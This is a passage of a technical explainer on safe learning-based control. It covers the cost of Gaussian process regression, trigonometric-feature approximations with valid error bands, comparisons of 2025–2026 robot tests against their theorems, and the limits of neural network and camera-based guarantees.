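Caution can sometimes be reduced without weakening the guarantee. Srinivasan and colleagues found the learned error ellipsoids too cautious for their simulated quadcopter and blended their shape with that of a ball. Conformal calibration rescales any shape it is given, so the coverage argument still holds, provided that nobody used the calibration data to choose the blend.

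### Computing time

Exact Gaussian process regression solves a system of linear equations, one per measurement, so its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. With 100,000 measurements, the system's matrix alone fills about 80 gigabytes. If halving the error takes 256 times the data, it takes about 17 million times the computing time.

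Faster approximations have existed for years, but a controller needs one with an error band that is still valid. Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, state that earlier approximations had no band that holds everywhere at once. Their own method works as follows:

1. Replace the kernel by a weighted sum of sine and cosine waves whose frequencies lie on a fixed grid.
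2. Keep the M waves with the largest weights. For the squared exponential kernel, the weights fall off very quickly as the frequency rises.
3. Fit one coefficient per wave. This requires solving a system with M equations, however many measurements there are.
4. Widen the band to allow for the waves left out.

Let e be an upper limit on the part of the function that the remaining waves cannot represent, and let Φ be the matrix of all wave values at the measured points. In a slightly simplified form, the band is

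|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ e + β σ(x)

β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + ΦᵀΦ/λ) − 2 ln δ ) + e √(N/λ).

Apart from the two terms with e, this is the determinant formula again, written for waves. The projection error e is at most 2B times the square root of the total weight of the discarded frequencies. For the tank, with B = 2 and waves that repeat after a distance of 2, e is at most 0.036 with 9 waves, 0.0033 with 13 and 0.00014 with 17. In the paper's simulated pendulum, e was so small that the last term added at most 0.2 to β with 400 measurements, compared with 20 from B alone.

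The number of waves grows quickly with the number of variables. The cut-off that gives 17 waves for the tank gives about 2,100 with three variables and 1.4 million with six, so with six variables the method saves nothing until the engineer has millions of measurements.

The theorem also assumes that the function repeats outside the region of interest. The paper shows that this adds little error if the period is long enough. For the squared exponential kernel, the error contains the factor exp(−(T − D)²/(2ℓ²)), where T is the period, D the width of the region and ℓ the length scale. For the tank, a period of 2 makes this factor about 0.000004. The pendulum simulation used a period of only 1.2 times the width of the region, which would give 0.61 for the tank but could be enough with a shorter length scale relative to the region's width.

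Jagdt and colleagues measured the time per planning step over 100 simulated runs. With the new method, the time hardly changed as the initial data set grew, whereas with exact regression it rose, so the new method was faster for large data sets. They show this in a graph but give no speed-up factor. Individual times varied more than with exact regression, because the number of waves depends on the fitted length scale. Exploration was about as informative as with the exact method.

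The test was easy in some respects. The planner looked only two to four steps ahead, and the assumed mass was wrong by less than 1 per cent. The researchers estimated B from noise-free samples, which a real pendulum doesn't provide. They used δ = 0.05 for each of the two states, so the theorem guarantees safety with probability 0.90, not 0.95.

Baumann and colleagues save computing time by replacing the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, for which computing time grows at most in proportion to the number of data points. In simulated tuning of a robot arm, their last update took 12.3 seconds, compared with about an hour for SafeOpt. They attribute the difference to the computing time of Gaussian processes, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. But SafeOpt had only about 410 data points, and a laptop can invert a matrix of that size in a fraction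 of a second. Repeated predictions over the whole grid of settings more likely explain the hour.

The saving makes the algorithm more cautious. The half-width of the algorithm's band can never be smaller than the Lipschitz constant times the averaging distance, however many experiments the robot runs. With the published values, this minimum is 1.75 × 0.5 = 0.875. The set of settings the algorithm accepted as safe stopped growing after about 60 experiments, while SafeOpt's set grew more slowly but ended up larger.

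An engineer can also choose whether to do the computing before or during operation. According to Schoellig and colleagues, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which calculates the safe states on a grid before operation, suits systems with few state variables. A barrier function needs little computing during operation, but finding a valid one is generally not automatic. A predictive filter avoids that search by solving a planning problem at every step. In simulations by Srinivasan and colleagues, adding error margins to the planner raised the average time per step for a car from 53 to 127 milliseconds.

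### What has run on real machines

The table lists tests from 2025 and 2026 and the main reason why the theorem may not cover each of them.

| Work | Tested on | Gap between theorem and test |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues | Real robot arm, three gains | The paper gives no derivation for the Lipschitz constant of 1.75 |
| Tokmak and colleagues | Real pendulum, two gains | The true norm has to resemble those of the random functions |
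| *Neural Barriers* | Physical experiments in wind | In one setting, the predicted error did not closely match the measured one for 35 seconds |
| Dubied and colleagues | Simulated quadrotor | Fixed β of 3 and softened limits |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Simulated car and quadcopter | The program leaves out the linearisation error |
| Jagdt and colleagues | Simulated pendulum | The researchers tuned the kernel on the data they used for the band |

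The robot arm started from the manufacturer's gains, a sensible and safe choice, and its performance improved without any failures. Both hardware tuning experiments took their safety rule from a theorem but relied on judgement for the most important constant or assumption. Both also learned only how performance depends on two or three gains, which is much easier than learning a law of motion.

Planners that use Gaussian process models of the motion have also run on several kinds of robot. Dubied and colleagues write that these methods work in practice but largely fail to provide theoretical guarantees that the robot stays within its limits. A common reason is how they predict uncertainty. Many replace the true distribution of future states with an approximate mean and covariance, and some treat the model errors at successive steps as independent. Independent errors largely cancel in the prediction,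 but a wrong model can repeat the same error at every step, so that the errors add up.

### Neural networks and cameras

Neural networks handle large data sets well, but Schoellig and colleagues say that reliably estimating a network's uncertainty is "a non-trivial problem". Engineers can, however, control the network's slope. If they limit how much each layer can stretch its input, the product of these limits is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network, which stability proofs can use.

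However, it does not measure how far the network is from the true function. Suppose a network predicts the tank's inflow with an error of at most 0.02 at level 0.4, and both the network and the true function have slopes no steeper than 1. At level 0.5, each may have changed by 0.1 in opposite directions, so the error may be as large as 0.22. The engineer again needs a slope limit for the unknown function, as with the Lipschitz envelope.

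Conformal margins avoid that limit, but their guarantee weakens as the system moves away from the calibration data and with each replanning step. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantee for controllers trained by trial and error without a model. A safety filter can add a guarantee if it has its own trustworthy model.

Camera inputs are harder still, because even a small image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 variables. With s = 1, the data formula requires 2^4098 times as many images to halve the error. Real images vary in far fewer ways than that, which is why networks can learn from them, but a proof would have to establish how few. The closest result that Srinivasan and colleagues cite is a 2022 planner by Chou, Ozay and Berenson that works from images, which they say has to stay close to its training data and needs dense coverage there. No published result up to October 2026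 seems to take an error band that holds everywhere and carry it from raw camera images through to safe motion on a real machine.

For now, an engineer can let the network estimate a few physical quantities, such as the water level, and treat its error as sensor error with a measured margin. That margin covers images like those in the calibration set, so it may be too small if the lens fogs up for the first time during operation.
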